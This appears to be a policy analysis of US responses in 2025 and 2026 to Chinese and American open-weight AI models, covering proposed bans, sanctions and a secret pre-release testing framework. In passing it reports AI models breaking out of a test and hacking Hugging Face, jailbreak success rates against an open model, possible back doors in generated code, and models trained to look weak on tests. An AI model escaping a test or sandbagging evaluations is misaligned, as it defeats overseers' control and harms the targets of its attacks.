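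The old conclusion looks shaky on hacking. In 2024 NTIA could point out that free hacking tools already existed and that open models were well behind. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but they were scarce and expensive. Publishing the weights also makes a difference. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, while none of the techniques worked on Claude with its protections on. Anthropic chose both the techniques and the rival model, but UK AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of open models.

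The requirement to exceed existing open models, however, still weighs against restricting nearly every current American open model, including gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 is already public, so an American company that releases a weaker model adds almost no danger, and stopping it would only leave Z.ai with less competition.

The hard case is an American model clearly better at hacking than any model the public can download. It could plausibly meet every part of the test, and officials would then have to weigh the benefits of release, which NTIA judged by the same standard. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have the same defensive tools as large companies. They also report that critics of the model say safeguards are harder to enforce after a release. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private but gave access to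 selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. So defenders chosen by a company can get much of the benefit even if the weights are not published.

If a Chinese lab matches the model and publishes its own weights four to seven months later, a restriction would gain about that much time. The delay could be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but would help little otherwise. The case for withholding such a model therefore depends less on the model than on how fast hospitals, water companies and browser makers can fix their systems, which neither CAISI nor its British counterpart has measured.

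## Attempts to restrict Chinese open models, 2025 to August 2026

The US government could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights, so officials who wanted Chinese open models out of the United States had to try to restrict their use by Americans. These efforts ran from February 2025 to August 2026, while other officials wrote and carried out a plan to promote American open models. By the end of that period, the government had barred DeepSeek from many government computers and from the work of military contractors, but the broader proposals had all failed or stalled.

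### Device bans and a decoupling bill

On 6 February 2025, within three weeks of R1's release, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The bill would stop federal employees from using the DeepSeek app on government devices, much as an earlier rule did for TikTok (Brown, 2025, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*). President Trump, however, called DeepSeek "a good development" and a cheaper way to use AI, according to Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns*. The legislative tracker wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill after it went to the House oversight committee (*No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, 2025).

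Individual agencies imposed their own restrictions. Senator Cotton (2026) noted in a letter to the Commerce secretary that the Department of War (the Pentagon) had barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and that other agencies had blocked access internally. A ban on the app is easy to justify because the app sends what people type to a company in China, but such a ban has little to do with open weights.

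Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have gone much further. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025), which was hostile to the bill, it would have prohibited the import and export of "AI technology" to or from China, restricted joint research and banned some investments. Read literally, the import clause would cover an American who downloaded DeepSeek's R1. The export clause could cover American open models such as Meta's Llama, since anyone in China can download them.

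### Four proposals that officials killed

In 2025, the executive branch privately considered its own ideas for restricting Chinese models. They became public on 20 July 2026 through Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on unnamed people close to the administration.

| Proposal | Who considered it | How it would have worked | Who would have felt it most |
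|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations | Commerce Department | Americans would need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to the listed Chinese labs | The labs, and American firms that work with them |
| Security advisory | National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office | A public warning about Chinese labs, with no legal force | Cautious buyers such as banks and government suppliers |
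| Executive order on hosting | White House | American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Cloud providers, and start-ups that rent models from them |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | The department would apply its existing powers over domestic supply chains to Chinese open models | Potentially any American business that used one |

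The Entity List governs exports, and an American who downloads a model exports nothing, so Axios overstated the list's effect when it described it as a way of cutting off American access to Chinese models. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the list on 16 January 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Z.ai continued to publish models, and American companies continued to use them. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

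A designation could still cause problems for American firms that exchange technical help with a lab. Cloud companies often prepare to serve a large model before its weights are released, and an American company might need a licence for its part of that work. Some firms would also drop a listed company's model voluntarily, to avoid questions from customers or regulators.

The hosting order would have had a larger effect. Nobody can guarantee that a model whose training data is private contains no back door, so the condition would have been almost impossible to meet. A cloud provider that charged a few dollars per million tokens, the units of text that models process, would have been liable for whatever a customer lost in a breach. Most providers would have removed the models. But a company running a copy on its own premises might not have counted as a host, so the order would have favoured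 large firms with spare hardware over start-ups that rent it.

The supply-chain rules had the widest reach, because Commerce can use such powers against a product itself. In 2024 it banned the sale of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, to Americans. The advisory was the mildest idea, but it might have worked fairly well. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies already refuse Chinese open models because of their origin, including companies that would run them on their own machines.

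Axios's sources credited the defeat of all four to officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation, and named Sriram Krishnan as a key voice. Relations with China may also have played a part in the DeepSeek case. According to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the White House held back from blacklisting the company to avoid escalating tensions with China. Neither outlet named the people who made the decision.

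In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft supply-chain rules that would have barred small businesses from using many of the best open models. That July, the AI Action Plan told NTIA, a Commerce agency, to encourage small businesses to use open models.

### Kimi K3

The idea of restrictions returned in 2026, before the release of the model usually blamed for reviving it. On 15 July, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that there had been weeks of rumours about a White House move. One possibility was to designate Chinese models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government. An unnamed senior official had also not ruled out executive action, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*.

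Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the next day. At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's own services, but the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and did so. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, but reported that it beat every other model in the company's tests.

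Outside rankings were close to that. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that K3 came third on one general index, second on another and first in a contest for building web pages. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) cautioned on release day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how well K3 did ordinary work. A week later, the British and American institutes found that K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models.

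K3's price worried American labs at least as much. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens. Once the weights were out, other companies could also host K3 and compete on price.

### Sanctions, blacklists and a cloud ban

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built models on "theft", and said officials were finding watermarks of American models in Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that a lab can recognise later. The next day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale while avoiding detection, and of copying Anthropic's Fable. Bessent added on X that for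 covert, industrial-scale distillation "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation, which produces smaller and more efficient models, was vital to open innovation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials were in effect distinguishing small-scale or authorised distillation from distillation through fake accounts and breaches of a company's terms. This distinction gave the administration a way to punish Chinese labs without attacking open weights, which it had spent a year promoting.

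Behind the scenes, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, debated harsher steps for several weeks. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, lists the main options:

- Sanctions. The Treasury can freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.
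- A trade blacklist of Chinese makers of open models.
- A ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers.

Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) also lists the option of declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The law does not let a president block trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

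The accusation against Moonshot was weaker than the officials made it sound. Moonshot denied it, and Lambert argued that Fable 5 had come out too late to contribute much to K3's training. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, who had moved to OpenAI by then, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, according to Uren. His view carries more weight than Moonshot's denial because OpenAI would have gained from the opposite conclusion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. None of this rules out large-scale distillation, and Bessent's watermarks would be good evidence if he published them. But if Moonshot could have built most of K3 without distillation, punishing distillation would slow Chinese labs without stopping them, which is also Fedasiuk's view.

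Just Security argues that a company alleging theft should go to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports of infringing goods. Anthropic would then have to prove its case and Moonshot could respond, whereas sanctions require neither. However, the commission's procedure suits physical imports better than files, and it is doubtful whether a model's answers are property that can be stolen.

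David Sacks, by now an outside adviser, had already taken the other side, writing on X on 19 July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's sources said that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. With Krishnan gone from the White House and the security hawks more vocal, opponents of a ban had fewer allies in the administration than a year earlier, though they had more in industry.

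### The letter of 24 July

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the opposition to restrictions. He urged the government not to ban Chinese models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, and used his first post on X to publicise an industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investors Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, as Tom's Hardware noted that day in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

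The signatories began with the economic argument that open weights let a hospital or factory use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and save expensive ones for hard problems. They wanted the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful extraction from closed models.

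OpenAI joined within days, followed by Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The version Microsoft published carries more than 200 names, but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban and favoured targeted controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Anthropic wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American ones. Just Security sees this as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open competitors.

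The letter never mentions China, though many accounts treat it as a defence of Chinese models. A company could sign it and still want the government to keep Kimi out of the country, and OpenAI may have done so. OpenAI signed, and Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that Brockman told reporters he did not support a ban. Yet the *New York Times* found OpenAI and Anthropic privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Most of the other signatories had their own commercial reasons for signing. The number of signatories is therefore evidence of wide support for open weights in general, but much weaker evidence of support for Chinese models.

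### Senator Cotton's proposal

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July asking for stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and active support for American open models. He also made a new proposal, to extend the military's DeepSeek rule to more Chinese models and forbid every government contractor to use them. He did not ask for a general ban on Chinese models.

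This rule is cleverer than the 2025 proposals because the government can set terms for its own suppliers without declaring an emergency or controlling what people download. It would also reach well beyond government work if suppliers found it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to keep two sets of tools. Cotton wanted this effect, and wrote that the rule would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

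His example was Cursor, a coding tool with an agent based on Moonshot's Kimi, which large defence contractors use to write military software. The main difficulty is that Cursor, an American company, trained the Kimi model further before selling it, so an official would have to decide how much American training makes a Chinese model American. The Atlantic Council raised the same question about bans in general, and about a derivative later hosted in Europe.

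Cotton warned that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American, citing a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The study found this effect when the user posed as part of the US government, a narrower finding than Cotton described, and Booz Allen said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally, according to Open Source For You. The finding is still a good reason for caution with military software, since a flaw does the same damage whether or not it was intentional.

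### Where the "80 per cent" comes from

Cotton also wrote, incorrectly, that nearly 80 per cent of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. People on both sides of the argument quote this figure, which would make any restriction very disruptive if it were true.

Cotton's footnote cites Luong's paper for the commission, in which Luong wrote that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz gave "a rough estimate" that 80 per cent of US start-ups use Chinese base models to develop their own versions. Luong cites an article in *The Economist* of 21 August 2025. In that article the partner, Martin Casado, said there was an 80 per cent chance that an entrepreneur seeking money from his firm was using a Chinese open model.

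Casado later corrected this, saying he had meant 80 per cent of the applicants that used open models, who were only 20 to 30 per cent of the total, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. That means 16 to 24 per cent of all applicants used Chinese open models, so Cotton's figure was three to five times too high even for the one firm it came from.

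VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) applied the figure to AI start-ups pitching to the firm, and The News International's *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* applied it to all American AI start-ups. The figure came from one investor's impression, in mid-2025, of the companies that approached one venture capital firm, not from a survey. By July 2026 it was almost a year old, and use of Chinese models had probably grown.

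Most of the better evidence covers the whole world. According to a *Financial Times* report quoted by VC Cafe, a study by MIT and Hugging Face found that new Chinese open models took 17 per cent of downloads over the year to late 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. Luong reports that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025 were Chinese. By then other developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, and a company may download a model once and serve millions of people.

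Figures for actual use are scarcer. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models, reported that DeepSeek's share had risen from about 9 to nearly 20 per cent since January, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so DeepSeek's share is probably lower elsewhere. Among larger companies, Airbnb says it runs a customer-service chatbot on Qwen, and Coinbase says it cut its AI spending nearly in half while using GLM-5.2 and Kimi. A ban would almost certainly have affected a sizeable minority of American start-ups and some well-known larger firms.

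### Could a ban on downloadable files work?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called a ban on China's open models "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available, and he thought an attempt might raise First Amendment problems. Tom's Hardware adds two practical reasons. A company can run a model on machines with no internet connection, where no regulator can see it. Companies also retrain and compress models and mix in their own data, which makes it hard to say when the result stops being a Chinese model.

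This is right about the files but too pessimistic about whether businesses would comply. K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and running it takes data-centre hardware that most firms rent. A rule aimed at a few dozen American cloud companies would be easy to check, and the companies would obey it. Banks, hospitals and listed companies have lawyers and auditors, and would not secretly run a banned model to save money. A ban would probably end most commercial use of the largest Chinese models within months, but not of the small ones.

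Criminals and foreign intelligence services would keep their copies, so a hosting ban would do almost nothing against the cyberattacks that officials gave as a reason for it. It might also make defence harder. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked real attack commands. It then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, as Uren describes. An American open model might have done the job too, and closed labs could give trusted defenders looser safeguards, so the episode supports having good open models more than having Chinese ones.

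A ban makes more sense as protection against back doors, since they would harm the American companies that use the model. Huang was too confident when he called the fear of Chinese back doors a misconception, because running a model privately does not reveal whether it will insert flaws into the code it writes. But nobody has published proof of a deliberate back door in a leading Chinese open model. Cotton's contractor rule suits this uncertainty because it protects the software where a flaw would do the most harm without restricting a start-up's chatbot.

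Another worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. This is a milder problem than dependence on foreign chips or minerals, because Beijing cannot take back weights that people already have, though it could block the release of new ones. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export limits on open-weight models. Under such limits, a company that had built everything around Kimi would be stuck with an ageing version. Users of any open model, including American ones, face the same risk if the developer stops releasing new weights.

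Just Security proposes to let any model into the American market, whatever its origin, once it has passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is fairer than a ban by nationality. But if Moonshot declined to take part, officials would face the same enforcement problem as under a ban, because they would have to keep an untested K3 off American computers.

### Competing instead

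At one point in late July the White House favoured bans on particular models over a blanket ban. It then backed away from bans for the time being and concentrated on making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's account of the *New York Times* reporting. One cause was the outcry from Silicon Valley. Another was probably diplomatic: Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then.

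In early August the White House left open-weight models out of its new pre-release testing arrangement. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was looking for ways to grow and promote American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). His office was one of the two that had considered a warning against Chinese models in 2025. The two positions are broadly compatible, since American models would struggle to win users abroad if the Chinese ones are better and cheaper, and officials could still issue a warning later.

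Officials had not permanently abandoned any of these measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) listed the Entity List, the hosting order, the supply-chain rules and the advisory as tools that remained available, and said the question of Chinese models was far from resolved. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that officials were still negotiating limits on access and government purchasing separately.

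Competing with Chinese open models also requires strong American ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model from June 2026, scored 47.7 on an independent index, below the 53.9 scored by Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. Harvey, a legal-technology company, built its new Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026) reported that on 21 August Sacks praised Harvey for Tenet and offered it as proof that American companies were building world-class specialised models.

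## Testing before release: the June 2026 order and the exemption for open models

The White House finished a system for testing American models at about the same time as it backed away from banning Chinese ones. The administration had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day and later supported a complete moratorium on state AI laws, but officials changed their minds because of how well closed models could hack by the spring of 2026. They designed the reviews around those models and left out open ones.

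### Why officials wanted to see models first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company withheld the model from public sale and gave about 50 organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. When it planned to add another 70, the White House objected. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the newcomers and the government.

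NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* attributes the June order to concern over this model. That is plausible, because even an official who dislikes regulation could want early access to a model that can break into banks and hospitals, both to learn what capabilities attackers may soon have and to use the model to repair government systems first.

In early May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials had renegotiated them from Biden-era agreements, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The White House was also drafting an executive order under which developers would give the government up to 90 days of access to a model before release, though some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump cancelled the signing in late May, saying the requirements could have hurt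 American competitiveness, and signed a narrower version on 2 June.

David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president, did much of the narrowing. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he cut the window to 30 days, kept the arrangement voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also pushed for a sentence ruling out licences. But Trump added the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the reviews had to consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This gave a role to the department that houses CAISI.

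### What the order set up

Much of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about cybersecurity. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Section 3 covers reviews of new models and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days for two tasks.

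The first was a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
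- choose, together with officials, the "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. The intended sequence is government, then selected defenders, then everyone else if the developer wishes. This suits a company that grants access in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it suits open weights badly because a developer who gives the files to fifty partners has to trust all fifty not to leak them.

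Trump's order does not distinguish open from closed models. Under the sentence that Sacks wanted, the section does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and "publication" clearly covers open weights. However, the benchmarks measure only cyber ability. An open model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even though biological weapons were the danger NTIA had analysed most carefully in 2024.

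### Three weeks in June

The government could restrict access to models even without a licensing system. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day.

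Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department acted after Amazon executives and NSA reviewers raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said its reviewers found that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

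Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government never published its evidence. But more than 100 security researchers also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. If Anthropic's description was accurate, the finding failed the marginal-risk test, because Fable added nothing to what other models already offered.

Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Sobhan (2026) also reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

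That same month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" ability, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI complied and opened the model on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI said that it sent names and officials responded. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then dropped the limits, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

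Neither episode broke the promise against licensing, which applied only to section 3 of the order. Commerce had used its older powers over exports, and OpenAI had agreed to a request. Still, companies knew by July what had happened to Fable, so closed developers had good reason to submit their next models even though submission was described as voluntary.

Commerce could shut down Fable because Anthropic still controlled access to it. The same pressure would not work on a developer that had already published its weights.

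Some European lawmakers called the cutoff a "kill switch". Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that it damaged the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad, at a time when 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI. Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, does not discuss open weights, but his argument applies to them. The June directive probably did more for the reputation of open weights abroad than anything in the Action Plan, because a foreign government that wants a model Washington cannot turn off can download one. In the summer of 2026, the best downloadable models were Chinese.

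### The August framework, as people briefed on it describe it

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The White House has not published the text. What the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them, nearly all of them anonymous, and mostly through a few news outlets. Axios' *Scoop* has the most detail on the contents. The published order and the reported framework compare as follows:

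| | Order of 2 June (published) | Framework of August (as people briefed on it describe it) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk |
| Who decides | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several offices run the review |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
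| Version of the model | Not specified | As close as possible to the one the company will release |
| Conditions | Protection of secrets, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once released |

The people briefed heard no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national-security risk. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that developers and the White House might interpret "state of the art" differently, though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably qualify. Without a clear definition, other developers cannot be sure whether their models qualify.

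The limit on employees is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their model during the review. This would be a real change, because developers use unreleased models internally. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the *government* holds a model, so the limit may apply to federal employees instead. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers internal use at all.

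Asking for near-final models has a similar trade-off. Testers see what customers will get, which can differ from early versions, but they see it after the company has set a launch date and has little time to retrain the model.

### The secret text

There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks, since companies could train a model to look weak on a published test and the tasks themselves might teach attackers something. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, accepted this point in Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order classified only the benchmarks and threshold. When Axios raised this distinction, an official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

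On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, while accepting that some parts might have to stay secret (ARI, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued that a text known only to the largest companies could steer the market towards those companies' models and would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework in order to legislate. CBS News (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had already filed a freedom-of-information request, arguing that the agencies involved could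 not claim executive privilege over a final decision.

Accounts differ on how far the exclusion went. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists "a variety of smaller companies" among those at the 4 August meeting. Both could be true if the small companies that attended sold closed models. Nvidia, the largest American company with a strong interest in open weights, had staff at the meeting.

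The secrecy poses a particular problem for open-weight developers, who cannot read the wording of their exemption. A company planning to publish a model's weights in six months does not know whether the exemption applies if it first sells the model as a closed service, or what officials would do if the model proved stronger than expected.

### An exemption already in doubt

On 4 August several outlets reported that the framework did not cover open models. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Axios, the text also includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their developers release them.

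When officials announced the exemption, they also told the industry that they were considering whether to add open models to the framework, according to Mitchell's sources. Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that an initially exempt open model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply. On 12 August, *WIRED* reported that the White House was preparing to bring open models into the framework once they reached the frontier. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described this as reversing, "or at least" softening, what companies had heard the week before.

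Nobody has publicly confirmed that the change took effect by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that it did not, because the administration could amend an unpublished document without telling anyone outside the participating companies. In September the president and a group of companies signed separate voluntary commitments, the White House Accord, which may have distracted officials from the change.

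The difference between the two versions matters little for now. The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, and no American open-weight model in August 2026, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, came close to that standard. Removing the word "closed" from the definition of a covered model would therefore very likely have left the list of covered models unchanged. The exemption will matter when an American company has an open model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, which is the case the reported change was meant to cover.

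### The case for leaving open models out

Outsiders most often attribute the exemption to White House concern about competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that officials appeared to worry less about Chinese models than about a few closed labs dominating the market. Sacks had voiced a similar fear in July. A month of review is also harder on a start-up than on Google. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing, though no account shows that he asked for the exemption.

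Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes the fullest argument for the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He writes that a closed developer controls a specific model, its safeguards and when customers get it, so reviewers have a definite system to examine. An open model, he argues, changes after release as people retrain it, compress it and connect it to tools. Within days, a federal test of the original may describe a model hardly anyone uses, while giving users of the altered versions a false sense of official approval. He would rather test systems where they run, with the passwords, network access and permission to execute code that they have in use.

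He is right that a test of published weights goes out of date, as Z.ai's rapid improvement on GLM-5.2 showed, but this is a reason to test open models differently. Testers can strip a model's safeguards and retrain it before measuring it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to estimate what a skilled outsider could do with it. Testing systems where they run would also miss the people who worry the NSA, since criminals would not let officials inspect their systems.

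Oktenli also fears that testing open models would push the government towards licensing. He means mandatory tests, and the framework is voluntary, but the worry is hard to dismiss after June. A company that submits an open model and is told it is dangerous will find it hard to publish the model anyway.

Some of the people the exemption was meant to help were unsure about it. Smaller companies told Nolan that customers might move to closed models that looked "government-approved", and developers working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. An optional review for open developers would have addressed these concerns with little added burden.

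Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. This seems doubtful, because Moonshot and Alibaba would have stayed outside a voluntary American scheme however it was worded. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer made this point when he said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for their models.

### One model, released two ways

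The case against the exemption is that open-weight releases go unreviewed, even though they are the only kind a company cannot take back. Suppose an American company finishes a model that hacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The company has not noticed that, with a little coaxing, the model will build working attacks on an old program that many hospitals still use. The company can sell the model as a closed service or publish the weights.

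| | Sold as a closed service | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Month before release | Officials may test it and find the hospital problem | Officials see it only if the company offers |
| Early access | The software's maker gets the model and starts on repairs | None, unless the company arranges it |
| Release day | Customers use it through the company's filters | Hospitals and criminals get the same files |
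| Someone discovers the weakness a week later | The company blocks such requests and closes accounts | The company can publish a safer version, but the first stays in circulation |
| Officials become alarmed | Commerce can cut off foreign users, as in June | They can warn hospitals and hurry the repair |
| A hospital wants to test its own systems | It needs the company's permission and may hit the filters | It can start at once, on its own machines |

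Open weights have the advantage only in the last row. The other rows favour the closed release, which is also the one that gets reviewed.

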